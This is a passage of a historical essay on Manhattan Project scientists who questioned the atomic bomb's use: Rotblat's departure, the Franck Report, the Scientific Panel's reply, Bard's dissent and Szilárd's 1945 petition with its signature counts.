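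Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared from the train between Washington and New York, and he never got it back. According to a Nuclear Museum profile, the spying accusation kept him out of the United States until 1964. His departure could do little to sway his colleagues at the time because he was forbidden to tell them why he left.

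Historians have questioned whether moral objections fully explain Rotblat's departure. Rotblat warned in 1985 that he had left out personal matters that were not unimportant. Wellerstein reports the view of his biographer, Andrew Brown, that Chadwick had an interest in removing Rotblat. Groves had made an exception to admit Rotblat, a Polish citizen, and was now quarrelling with the British over French scientists who wanted to return to Paris, where their former chief, Joliot-Curie, was a known Communist. Sending away everyone in the mission who was not British would have made Chadwick's life easier. But Wellerstein also notes that the French quarrel surfaced only in December, while Rotblat said he had asked to leave in October. The quarrel may simply have given Chadwick a second reason to agree. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, Brown (2025) still says Rotblat left on moral grounds.

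Some details of Rotblat's account are doubtful. He remembered arriving at Los Alamos in January 1944, but Norris notes that Groves's appointment book places Rotblat in Washington on 25 February. In 1989 Rotblat gave a milder version of the dinner remark, in which subduing the Russians was one purpose of the project. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also reports papers inconsistent with parts of his account. The remark cannot have been his final reason for leaving, since he kept working for months after hearing it. Rotblat gave the intelligence about Germany as the deciding reason, and its timing fits much better.

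### Robert Wilson's meeting

Political talk was common at Los Alamos. Rotblat remembered evenings when twenty or twenty-five people, sometimes including Oppenheimer and Bohr, discussed what to do with Germany after the war, but they mostly avoided discussing the bomb. Wilson decided to bring it up. He had been a pacifist before the war, and early in the project he had asked Oppenheimer why the Russians were not involved, but Oppenheimer had changed the subject.

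Sometime between January and April 1945, Wilson put up notices for a meeting on the impact of "the gadget", the laboratory's name for the bomb. Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with the Army's security officers. Wilson said it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to come. About twenty people, including Victor Weisskopf, met in the building that housed the cyclotron to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

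Oppenheimer, in Wilson's words, "dominated the meeting". He drew attention to the conference that would open in San Francisco on 25 April to found the United Nations. The group thought the delegates would reach a poor peace settlement if they didn't know that an atomic bomb was possible, since other countries could make one if Los Alamos could. Wilson and his friends also suspected that the military would keep the bomb secret after the war unless someone had first demonstrated it dramatically. They left agreeing that they should finish the bomb and demonstrate it. Wilson did not say whether the group meant a demonstration in an empty place or on a military target.

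Thirty-seven years later he called this a rationalization, and it has obvious weaknesses. The delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, three weeks before the first test, and the laboratory kept working after the deadline had passed. The argument also didn't require bombing a city, since a public test would have shown the world that the weapon worked. Oppenheimer may already have gone further. According to FAS, he believed by late 1944 that only the bomb's use would make the public understand it well enough for sensible policy.

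### Why the others stayed

Rotblat listed the reasons his colleagues gave him for staying on the project, some at the time and some much later. The most common was curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and would wait until after the test to join the debate about using the bomb. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A few agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral worries and were content to let other people decide.

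The best evidence from the time points to the war with Japan, though it mainly concerns officials. In May 1943 the Military Policy Committee, which supervised Groves, discussed where to use the first bomb and favoured a concentration of the Japanese fleet. The members reasoned that if the bomb failed to explode, it would sink in deep water, and that the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from it. Roosevelt and Churchill also had Japan in mind at Hyde Park. The men in charge were considering a target other than Germany while many of the physicists still thought they were in a race with Hitler.

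Groves also recorded the pressure to continue. On 27 March 1945 the under secretary of war asked him whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves said he had heard no rumours of it, although Wilson's meeting may already have taken place. He added that flinching would cause a complete mess and damage the reputations of everyone who had backed the project or merely allowed it. According to Byers, who quotes Groves's note of the conversation, the two men agreed that Germany's defeat would remove the "race element" but not the need to go ahead. Feynman described a different kind of pressure to the BBC shortly before his death, saying that in the rush to finish he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

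A speech Oppenheimer gave soon after the war offers some support for curiosity as a motive. In November 1945 he told the Association of Los Alamos Scientists that the pursuit of the bomb had been inevitable and that scientists must expand people's understanding and control of nature, according to the museum's summary in *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech*. He was by then defending a bomb that had killed a great many people, so the speech is weaker evidence of what he thought a year earlier.

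The evidence that Los Alamos scientists trusted their leaders comes mostly from later recollections. Their absence from Szilárd's petition of July 1945 is weak evidence of trust, because they had little chance to sign it. Recollections are also the main evidence that people at Wilson's meeting hoped a bomb the world knew about would force a lasting peace, though the Scientific Panel put a version of that hope in writing in June 1945.

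### Was the race a mistake?

One argument in AI policy is that the race with Germany was an illusion. Germany gave up on a wartime bomb in 1942, so the scientists who pressed for an American programme deterred nobody and mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. If the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death, the great powers might have found it easier to agree on how to control it. On this view, people working on AI could make the same mistake about a rival country's programme. Preston (2017) likewise calls the Allied belief in a German bomb programme mistaken, and blames fragmentary intelligence and fear of the worst case.

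This judgement is too harsh for 1939 to 1942. *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment* points out that the German project began before Einstein's letter, and that until 1942 the Americans mostly saw themselves as catching up. In Ord's comparison of the national programmes, Germany's had moderate political support in 1939, a year before Britain's did. The United States spent over a hundred times as much in the last three years of its effort as in the first three. An American physicist comparing the two countries in 1941 had good reason to think Germany was ahead. The argument's supporters can accept this, since people may act reasonably on a belief that turns out to be false.

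The estimate of a decade is a guess. Britain had already worked out that a bomb was feasible, and the Soviet Union had its own programme, though it relied heavily on American secrets. The argument is much stronger for the years after 1942. Groves set up a group to gather intelligence on the German bomb only in late 1943, when his own factories were already under construction. He then set a standard of proof that the British could not meet. The Americans had spent heavily on trying to build a bomb first, but very little on finding out whether anyone else was trying to build one.

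Better intelligence might not have stopped the scientists. FAS suggests that the British could have ended the project in the summer of 1943 by insisting that there would be no German bomb, because Los Alamos had only just opened and relied on the German threat to recruit scientists. But the Military Policy Committee had discussed Japan as a target that May, and Groves did not believe Perrin. The news would have mattered more to the physicists, who had put little work into the bomb by then and could still have declined to come. When Germany's surrender removed all doubt two years later, the first test was ten weeks away, and nearly everyone stayed to finish the weapon.

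## The Franck Report and the Scientific Panel's answer, June 1945

In the spring of 1945 Los Alamos was hurrying to finish the bomb, but the Met Lab in Chicago had largely completed its work, and its scientists had time to think about what would come afterwards. In June seven of them wrote the Franck Report, which urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. Five days later the Interim Committee's four-man Scientific Panel reported that it saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Both groups wanted to prevent another world war, but they disagreed about how the bomb's first use would affect the chances of one. The panel also had better access to the government, since it joined the committee's discussions of the bomb, while the Chicago group had to carry its case to Washington by hand.

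### The meetings of 31 May and 1 June

All four members of the panel joined the Interim Committee's meeting on 31 May. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) summarizes the notes of the meeting, where the committee discussed the bomb's likely effect on Japan, whether to inform the Soviet Union, and the problem of "undesirable scientists". Its members wanted the greatest psychological effect and agreed that the best target would be a vital war plant with a large workforce, "closely surrounded by workers' houses". The historian Barton Bernstein reads this as an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, since women and children would have been in the houses.

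The idea of a demonstration came up over lunch, according to *The Interim Committee Report*, a chapter of the official history. OSTI's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, another government account, attributes the suggestion to Lawrence, while von Hippel (2010), in *James Franck*, attributes it to Arthur Compton. Others objected that the bomb might fail to explode, that the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or move American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration would waste the shock of surprise. These worries were reasonable, but there was little time to examine them over lunch. The panel left with the task of reporting whether "any kind of demonstration" seemed likely to end the war without an attack on a live target.

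The committee met executives from DuPont, Union Carbide and two other contractors on 1 June. The same day, before it had the Scientific Panel's answer, it concluded that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. Stimson briefed Truman on the committee's views on 6 June. The Chicago scientists had not yet finished their report, so they were trying to reverse advice that had already reached the President or was on its way to him.

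### Franck and his committee

Compton briefed his Chicago staff on 2 June. According to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, also part of the official history, he was convinced that scientists should have a large part in the decision, and his briefing prompted a burst of activity. James Franck wrote a first draft on 5 June. The next day Compton appointed six panels to study the consequences of nuclear energy after the war, with Franck in charge of the one on social and political questions. The group finished its report on 11 June. It was working through official channels, since Compton, the director of its members' laboratory, had asked for their views.

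Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, had resigned his chair at Göttingen in 1933 in public protest against the Nazi law that drove Jews out of the civil service. In the First World War he had worked in Germany's gas-warfare programme, testing masks in a room full of poison gas. Von Hippel, Franck's grandson, suggests that this may have made him more alert to the ethics of a new weapon. When Compton asked him to run the Met Lab's chemistry division, Franck made it a condition that he could put his views on the bomb's use to a policymaker at the highest level if it was ready for use and no other country had built one first. Robert Bacher had also bargained, but with the Army and over how he would work at Los Alamos.

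The other members were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilárd. Rabinowitch drafted the report, but he later credited Franck and Szilárd with its emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan. Most of the group probably knew little about the plans for an attack. Stearns may have been an exception, because a "Dr. Stearns", probably the same man, attended the Target Committee (1945) meeting at Los Alamos on 10 and 11 May, where officers and scientists discussed which Japanese cities to bomb.

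### The case against a surprise attack

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, claimed no authority on questions of national policy. They wrote that events had made them "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware, and that they therefore had a duty to speak. Their case comes down to five steps:

1. The United States can keep its monopoly for only a few years, whatever it does about secrecy or uranium ore.
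2. After that, a larger stock of bombs will not protect it from sudden attack, so its safety will depend on an international agreement.
3. If an agreement is possible, a surprise attack on Japan may destroy the trust needed to reach it.
4. If no agreement is possible, an arms race is coming, and a surprise attack on Japan will start it too soon.
5. In either case, therefore, the United States should not make a surprise attack on Japan.

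The Franck Report gave good reasons to doubt that the American monopoly would last. Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940, and after the war the American scientists would scatter to universities and keep working on related problems. Friendly countries controlled the largest known uranium deposits, but the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was very unlikely to lack large reserves of its own. The report estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the report.

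The second step assumes that the attacker in a nuclear war would have an overwhelming advantage. An enemy could hide bombs in every major American city and set them off together. The group calculated that a bomb containing 20 kilograms of material, with 6 percent of it undergoing fission, would equal 20,000 tons of TNT and destroy about three square miles. Ten tons of material could therefore wipe out 500 square miles or more. A rival who feared that America would outgun him might strike first for that reason. Without an agreement, the group saw no protection except dispersing the country's cities and factories, which it admitted would be staggeringly difficult. The group seems to have underrated how much the fear of retaliation would deter an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of warheads each, and neither attacked the other, though nobody in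 1945 could safely have counted on that.

The Franck Report assumed that every nation would want to prevent nuclear war, so only a lack of trust could prevent an agreement. It argued that a country that secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it would struggle to persuade others that it wanted to abolish it. Americans might be horrified too, since the United States had not used its large stocks of poison gas and polls showed that the public would oppose using gas even to shorten the war. The report therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations, then the name of the wartime alliance, "on the desert or a barren island". America could then offer to give up the weapon if others joined in supervising it. A control board might ration uranium ore or track every pound mined. The report did not rule out attacking Japan with the bomb after the demonstration,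 if the United Nations and the American public approved, and perhaps after an ultimatum.

If no agreement was possible, the group wanted to delay the race as long as possible. The project had needed about three years and enormous plants to make its first bomb material. The next stage was to convert the common forms of uranium and thorium into bomb material, which the group expected to produce a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until then, the group thought it better for other countries to work "on the basis of guesswork", without knowing that a bomb would go off, and an attack on Japan would remove that doubt.

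A demonstration would remove it just as well. The group wrote that if the chances of control were slight, even an early demonstration might be against American interests. It wanted a demonstration only if an agreement was within reach, a condition people often forget when they recall the report. The report advised against a surprise attack in either case.

### Where the argument is weak

The five steps do not account for the lives a surprise attack might save. Even if it spoiled an agreement or brought the arms race forward, it could still be the right choice if it saved enough lives in the war with Japan. Franck and his colleagues wrote only that the later harm "may" outweigh the gain, and they had little information to judge by. In his draft of 5 June, Franck had written that the bomb would probably not be needed to defeat Japan and would probably not shorten the war much. On 18 June, Truman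 met the Joint Chiefs of Staff to review plans to land on Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, on 1 November. He heard a range of casualty estimates, and historians still argue over how large they were.

The Franck Report also underestimated the bomb's power. It doubted that the first bombs, "of comparatively low efficiency and small size", would break Japan's will to fight, and it expected an explosion equal to 20,000 tons of TNT to be ten years away. Five weeks later, Groves estimated the first test at 15,000 to 20,000 tons or more in a letter to Stimson, which Wellerstein reproduces in *The Most Awful Responsibility*. The error made the sacrifice the report asked for look smaller than it was. Compartmentalization may have contributed to the error, since the Chicago laboratory did not design the bomb.

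The argument about trust works only if Stalin was open to an agreement. The historian David Holloway, whom von Hippel quotes, thinks that nothing the United States did could have stopped Stalin from wanting a bomb. Stalin also knew about the project from his spies, so America would have earned little credit with him by revealing it. Von Hippel still believes that Hiroshima got the arms race off to a fast start, because Stalin had not made his own programme a high priority before then. But Stalin would have learned much the same from a successful demonstration in front of Soviet observers.

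The historian Martin Sherwin points out that the Chicago scientists and officials in Washington both believed an atomic attack would shock the Soviet Union. The scientists thought the shock would ruin any negotiation, but Stimson wrote in his diary in May that the bomb would be the "master card" of American diplomacy.

Delay would have required the United States to conceal a working bomb for the five or six years that the next stage would take, but the Franck Report had already argued that secrecy could not protect the country "for more than a few years". The report partly recognized this problem, conceding in its summary that information might leak and start the race anyway, and that continued secret work would make other nations more suspicious.

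### Delivery in Washington

Franck, Compton and Compton's deputy, Norman Hilberry, took the report to Washington on 12 June, but they did not see Stimson. Von Hippel writes that Stimson was out of town. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), he was in Washington and an aide lied to Franck about it. They left the report with an assistant instead of getting the hearing Franck had bargained for.

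Stimson's office received the report with a cover note from Compton, the scientists' director. Compton urged Stimson to study the report but complained that it ignored "the probable net saving of many lives" from using the bomb. He added that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next one.

Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report. On 26 June George Harrison, his assistant for the atomic project, sent him a memorandum reminding him of the scientists' objections and summarizing their basic arguments. Stimson probably knew the arguments by then, but the Interim Committee had confirmed its advice five days earlier. Rabinowitch later described the feeling in Chicago that "we were surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall". The scientists could write to Washington or go there and talk to someone, he said, but they never got a reaction.

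### What the Army cut

In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify the report. Chicago scientists were then campaigning for civilian control of atomic energy, and the officer who passed on the request believed they wanted to show that they had discussed the bomb's political problems before Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found the list of eight changes that the Army gave Rabinowitch in February.

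A few of the changes protected technical information. The Army cut references to thorium, probably because Groves had been secretly trying to corner the world's supply. The group had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, and the censor changed this to a thousand, probably because a million hinted at the hydrogen bomb. Other changes were purely political. The Army removed the sentence saying that how nuclear weapons first became known to the world was of great, "perhaps fateful importance". It also removed the warning that surprise use could destroy the chances of an agreement, and the final appeal to treat the bomb as a matter of long-range policy. The group had written that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone". The censor replaced this with a phrase about considerations of military tactics, which was less insulting to officers.

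Someone obliterated one more sentence so thoroughly, with ink and typed x's, that Wellerstein could not read it until he found an original copy in the National Archives in 2014. The sentence follows the explanation that scientists had built the bomb out of fear of Germany, and it expresses the group's worry that an early, unannounced attack might cause other nations "to regard us as a nascent Germany". Wellerstein is not quite sure of the word "nascent", but he is sure the sentence had no bearing on security.

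The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch had helped found, printed the edited report in May 1946. *The "Franck Report"* (1945), as it later circulated, differs from the original in ways that go beyond the Army's list, and it is unclear who made all the changes. It omits the doubt that the first bombs would break Japan's will, and the passage about needing five or six years to build a stockpile, which was the most specific reason for delay. It also describes a 20,000-ton explosion as a present possibility, when the original placed it ten years ahead. These changes make the group appear to have understood the bomb's power better in June 1945 than it did.

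### The panel's two pages

The Scientific Panel finished its answer, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), on 16 June, and Oppenheimer signed it for all four members. The panel wanted the bomb's first use to help improve international relations, and it recognized an obligation to the United States to help save American lives in the war with Japan. It recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China, before the bomb was used, that the United States had made considerable progress on atomic weapons and might have them ready during the war. It also recommended asking these countries how they could cooperate to make the new weapon help improve international relations.

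The panel then reported that its colleagues disagreed about how to use the bomb. Some favoured a purely technical demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them now would weaken America's position in negotiations. Others favoured immediate military use to save American lives. They also thought it would improve the international outlook, since they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The panel was closer to the second view, and wrote that it could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war."

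The panel expected military use to help bring peace, while Franck and his colleagues expected it to do harm. Neither side had much evidence for its prediction. The panel did not mention the Chicago scientists' other argument, that early use would start an arms race sooner than the United States should want.

The Scientific Panel did not explain why a demonstration would fail or list the kinds it had considered. This may be partly because the Interim Committee had asked whether a demonstration could end the war. Franck's group had wanted one mainly to make it easier to reach an agreement on international control of nuclear weapons afterwards, and a demonstration that left Japan fighting might still have done that. The panel was also choosing between a test with no target and an attack designed to force a surrender. It did not discuss a demonstration followed by an ultimatum, which Franck's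 group had proposed.

At the end the panel denied having any special competence "in solving the political, social, and military problems" of atomic power. This was honest, but it undermines the advice before it. The four physicists were well placed to judge whether a bomb would explode and what it would look like from a distance, but whether the sight would persuade Japan's leaders to surrender was a political and military question. An official could still read the two pages as saying that four eminent scientists had found a demonstration would not work.

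Compton had commissioned the Chicago report, but four days after delivering it he joined in the advice against it. Lawrence also joined in that advice, although he may have been the first to suggest a demonstration to the committee.

### The decision of 21 June and Ralph Bard's dissent

The Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June. According to Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings Held at the White House* (1945), the committee wanted the United States to use the bomb on Japan "at the earliest opportunity", without warning, and on "a dual target", meaning a military installation or war plant with other buildings around it. The committee had recommended essentially the same thing three weeks earlier.

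The scientists had more success with the proposal to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb. Harrison noted that many of them supported it whether or not they agreed with the Franck Report. The Interim Committee advised Truman to mention at the coming conference of Allied leaders that the United States was preparing to use a new weapon against Japan. This was much less than the panel had wanted, which was to ask four countries for their suggestions. Only Britain had a formal say, under an earlier agreement that neither it nor the United States would use the bomb without the other's consent. Britain consented on 4 July at a meeting of the Combined Policy Committee (1945) that James Chadwick attended. By then the Interim Committee had recommended revoking the requirement.

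Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, dissented. In *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb* (Bard, 1945), he told Stimson on 27 June that Japan should have two or three days' warning before the bomb was used. He was thinking mainly of America's standing as "a great humanitarian nation", but he also sensed that the Japanese government was looking for a way to surrender. He suggested that American emissaries meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the China coast after the Allied conference. They could explain what the Soviet Union was likely to do, say something about the bomb, and pass on any assurances the President wished to give about the emperor. Bard thought nobody in the country could say much about the plan's chances, and wrote that "the only way to find out is to try it out."

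Unlike a demonstration, his proposal would not have used up a bomb. It was also a way to find out how Japan would react, whereas the panel had simply given its opinion. American codebreakers soon found some support for his hunch. A cable they summarized on 12 July showed that the emperor wanted Soviet help to end the war, though another, reported five days later, showed the Japanese foreign minister rejecting unconditional surrender.

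The historian Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard took his proposal to Truman in person. Bernstein replies that Bard later denied any such meeting and that the White House appointment logs support the denial. If Bernstein is right, even a committee member in high office did not get his dissent to the President directly. The draft warning to Japan that Stimson sent Truman in July did not mention a new weapon, but his covering memorandum, published by the State Department, shows that he expected to revise the draft if the warning went out together with the bomb. The Allies' Potsdam Declaration of 26 July threatened Japan with destruction but did not mention an atomic bomb.

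### Would a demonstration have worked?

A demonstration was possible. On 16 July the project tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert, much the kind of place Franck's group had in mind. Nobody could have shot down an aircraft there or moved prisoners into range. Those objections, raised at the lunch on 31 May, apply to a demonstration over Japan, which Franck's group had not proposed. The risk that the bomb would fail was serious in June, but the test removed much of that risk for the plutonium design, 25 days after the committee had given its advice.

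A demonstration after the test would have used up one of the few bombs available. According to a telegram that Stimson showed Truman on 24 July, the project would have one plutonium bomb ready about 6 August, another about 24 August and perhaps three in September. A uranium bomb was also due in early August. Using one of the first two in a demonstration would have left only one for use against Japan until the next was ready, perhaps a couple of weeks later.

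A demonstration alone seems unlikely to have ended the war. Japan's leaders did not surrender at once when they learned that Hiroshima had been destroyed. The emperor made his decisions at conferences on 9 and 14 August, after the Soviet Union had declared war, and by the second conference the United States had destroyed Nagasaki too. An explosion on a barren island would presumably have moved Japan's leaders less than the destruction of a city.

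A demonstration might have done more as part of a larger offer. Alperovitz argues that a Soviet declaration of war and a promise to let Japan keep its emperor would have brought surrender without an atomic attack, and that senior American officials knew this. Other historians whom Burr cites are doubtful. Herbert Bix thinks Japan's leaders would "probably not" have surrendered even with a clear promise about the emperor. Richard Frank points to a July Allied intelligence estimate that the Japanese army would accept only terms that allowed it to rise again, which he thinks no Allied government could have accepted. On this evidence, the panel was probably right that a demonstration alone would not end the war. The evidence does not show whether one would have helped with international control, which mattered more to Franck's group.

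### Was use ever an open question?

Groves told Truman in April that "the target is and was always expected to be Japan". Alperovitz and Sherwin nevertheless argue that Truman made "a real decision", because he could choose between various forms of diplomacy and warfare. Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Groves's biographer Norris sees Truman's decision as one not to override existing plans.

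The records from June fit Bernstein and Norris better. The committee asked how and where to use the bomb, and considered a demonstration only in a lunchtime conversation and two pages from the panel. In an interview around 1963, Groves dismissed the idea that a formal presidential paper would have ordered an attack on a given place after a given date. Wellerstein warns that Groves's later recollections are self-serving, but nothing in the June documents suggests that anyone was preparing to ask Truman whether to use the bomb.

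On 29 May George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, spoke of the "opprobrium which might follow from an ill considered employment of such force". The History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings* names Marshall as the only high-level official with recorded doubts before Hiroshima about using the bomb on cities. Stimson came close to expressing such doubts on 6 June, when he told Truman that he disliked the bombing of whole cities because it hurt America's reputation. In the same conversation he worried that the bombing might leave the atomic bomb without good targets. Franck's group was making a similar argument about reputation that week, so Stimson might have listened to part of it if they had met.

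Truman may not have understood what he was approving. On 25 July he wrote in his journal that "soldiers and sailors are the target and not women and children". Wellerstein argues, against most scholars, that Truman meant this and was mistaken about the plan. If so, he never weighed the Franck Report's central objection, that the United States would be the first to use an indiscriminate weapon on civilians.

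The plans could still change when someone with authority insisted. Stimson removed Kyoto, Japan's former capital, from the target list, and Truman backed him. Years later, Groves still called this "interference". On 10 August, when Groves reported that the next bomb would be ready sooner than expected, Marshall wrote on the memorandum that nobody was to drop it on Japan without the President's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that afternoon that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. Henry Wallace, who was there, wrote in his diary that Truman said he did not like the idea of killing "all those kids".

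## The Szilárd petition and the Chicago poll, July 1945

Leo Szilárd had tried to reach the President before he joined Franck's committee. In July 1945, after the Interim Committee confirmed its advice to bomb Japan without warning, he tried again by circulating a petition that asked Truman, on moral grounds, to limit the use of the bomb. About 150 scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge signed a version of it. No one at Los Alamos did, and Truman never received it. The same month, 150 Chicago scientists voted in a secret poll on how to use the bomb, and people have since quoted the results to support opposite conclusions.

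### The visit to James Byrnes

In January 1944, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, Szilárd urged Vannevar Bush to speed up work on the bomb. He argued that unless it was used in this war, the public would not understand its power or accept the sacrifices peace would require. By March 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, he had changed his mind. He wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt warning of an arms race with the Soviet Union and suggesting a delay in using the bomb. He also asked for international controls and a cabinet-level committee that would listen to scientists.

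The following account comes from Szilárd's *Reminiscences* (1968), which his wife edited from tapes he made about fifteen years after the events. Einstein wrote him a letter of introduction, and Eleanor Roosevelt gave him an appointment for 8 May. He showed the memorandum to Arthur Compton and expected a scolding for going outside channels, but Compton said he hoped the President would read it. A few minutes later the radio reported Roosevelt's death. Szilárd knew many people who could have reached Roosevelt but none who could reach Truman. He reasoned that such a large project must employ somebody from Kansas City, Truman's part of the country, and three days later he had an appointment at the White House. Truman's appointments secretary, Matthew Connelly, read the memorandum and sent him to James Byrnes in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Walter Bartky, the associate director of the Met Lab,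 and Harold Urey went with him.

Szilárd and his colleagues didn't understand why Truman had chosen Byrnes, who held no public office at the time, and guessed that he might run atomic energy after the war. Byrnes was Truman's personal representative on the Interim Committee, and according to the Nuclear Museum he recommended using the bomb at its meeting on 1 June. He was one of the few people who could have changed the committee's advice, but Szilárd didn't know he had a part in it.

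The conversation went badly. When Szilárd said that the Soviet Union might soon have a bomb, Byrnes answered that Groves had told him there was no uranium in Russia. Szilárd thought there was bound to be low-grade ore. He also wanted the government to put off even testing the bomb until it had a postwar policy. Byrnes asked how anyone would get Congress to pay for atomic research without showing results for the two billion dollars already spent. He added that the Soviet Union might be easier to move out of Eastern Europe if American military power impressed it, and reminded Szilárd that he came from Hungary. Szilárd was "completely flabbergasted" by the idea of using the bomb in this way, and worried far more about a race that might destroy both countries than about Hungary. He later conceded one point to Byrnes, because he decided that governments make policy only under pressure and that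 a secret bomb would have put no pressure on anyone.

On the way home, Szilárd visited Oppenheimer, who was in Washington for the Interim Committee. Oppenheimer thought the Russians would understand if the United States told them beforehand what it planned to do. Szilárd replied, "They'll understand it only too well."

The Army was furious about the trip. Groves summoned Bartky and told him that Szilárd had seriously breached security, because Byrnes was not used to looking after secret papers. Byrnes, however, was a member of the government's own committee on the bomb. Szilárd believed that Compton set up Franck's committee to calm the uproar by giving the discussion an official form.

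### Two drafts

By July Szilárd no longer expected to change the decision, but he wanted scientists to go on record against bombing Japanese cities. He wanted them to object on moral grounds because the Franck Report had argued mainly from consequences. He explained this in a cover letter of 4 July 1945 to colleagues at other sites. Many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against their government's crimes, he wrote, even though those Germans would have risked their lives and liberty by protesting. He argued that the project's scientists risked only the displeasure of the people in charge. They also had a special responsibility, in his view, because the public knew nothing of the bomb and only they could "form an opinion and declare their stand".

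The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilárd, 1945), is dated 3 July. In it, Szilárd asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". He called them "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and said that American aircraft over Japan were using the methods Americans had condemned when Germany bombed England. Some colleagues told him they would sign something milder, so he removed both passages.

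The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilárd, 1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the test in New Mexico. In it, Szilárd asked that the United States not use atomic bombs unless it had published in detail the terms it would impose on Japan, and Japan, knowing those terms, had refused to surrender. If Japan did refuse, he asked that Truman himself decide whether to use the bomb, taking the moral responsibilities into account.

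The two versions differ less than their closing requests do. The condition about published terms was already in the body of the first draft, and Szilárd moved it into the request. But he now openly accepted that a Japanese refusal might force the United States to use the bomb, where the first draft had mentioned only re-examining the question. He also added a more practical argument that if rival powers held such weapons without any control, American cities would be in constant danger, and a country that had shown no restraint would find it harder to bring the weapons under control. This argument made the final text less purely moral than the cover letter had promised.

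Neither version asks for a demonstration, though later accounts often say the petition did. Szilárd left it out because the signers disagreed about it. He told Compton on 19 July that some of them wanted to keep the bomb hidden until the government had settled its policy, since showing it might start a race with Russia. Others wanted an early demonstration because they feared that secrecy would make other nations distrustful. Szilárd's file on the petition contains drafts of a letter to Stimson that describe the same split.

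The final request was also modest enough that the government could claim to have met much of it. Nine days later the Allies published terms at Potsdam, and Japan did not accept them. The terms gave little detail and left out the emperor's future, so Szilárd could have objected that his first condition had not been met. A variant dated 13 July would have been harder to satisfy. Its signers wanted Japan to be given convincing warnings that a new weapon would be used if it refused to surrender, and America's allies to share responsibility for using it. The Potsdam Declaration contained no such warning.

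### Counting the signatures

Gest (2001), in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, counted the signatures in the National Archives. He had signed at Oak Ridge as a young researcher and later found that published accounts omitted or miscounted the Oak Ridge signers. The table combines his figures with those for the first draft and the published list of names.

| Version | Site | What the signers asked for | Signatures |
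|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | Chicago | No use in the present phase of the war | 59 |
| 13 July | Site not given | No use without acceptable surrender terms, warnings and allied agreement | 18 |
| 17 July | Chicago | No use unless Japan has refused published terms | 67 to 70 |
| July, separate text | Oak Ridge | A description and demonstration of the weapon before unrestricted use | At least 67 |

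Gest got about 152 by adding the last three rows. He left out the draft of 3 July, many of whose signers presumably signed again two weeks later. The lowest published figures, around 65, cover only the final Chicago text. Mitchell gives 180 in *On July 4, 1945* (2025) but "over 150" in *The First Nuclear Protest*. A total of 180 would have to include signers Gest missed or count some people twice.

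The published list for 17 July has 70 names with job titles. About twenty of the signers were physicists, nearly as many were chemists, and a dozen worked in biology or health. Eugene Wigner, Bartky and the director of the biology division signed. About twenty signers had "junior" or "research assistant" in their titles. The list includes a technician, a staff sergeant and a "computer", which then meant a person who did calculations. Szilárd and J. J. Nickson are the only members of Franck's seven-person committee on the list. Franck is not on it, although Szilárd remembered him as willing to sign if the petition went through official channels.

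Szilárd recalled that no chemists had signed the first draft. When he asked why, they told him that the only question was whether using the bomb would save more lives than continuing the war without it. This disturbed him. In Berlin in the early 1930s he had heard Germans decide against opposing Hitler because they thought it would do no good, and he thought the chemists, too, were considering only results. But an argument against bombing a city has to address their question, and Szilárd offered no estimate of the lives that either choice would save. The milder wording of the final version may have won some of the chemists over. But if there really were none among the first 59 signers, several of those signers must have dropped out before the final version. Otherwise, Szilárd exaggerated the chemists' absence.

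The best available figure for the size of the Chicago staff comes from the July poll. Its organizer reported that 150 voters made up about two-thirds of the academic staff, excluding the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division. This implies a staff of about 225, so the 70 signers would be roughly three in ten. The comparison is inexact because at least one signer worked at Argonne, and the technician and the sergeant may not have counted as academic staff. Still, a large minority of the laboratory probably supported the petition.

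### Oak Ridge

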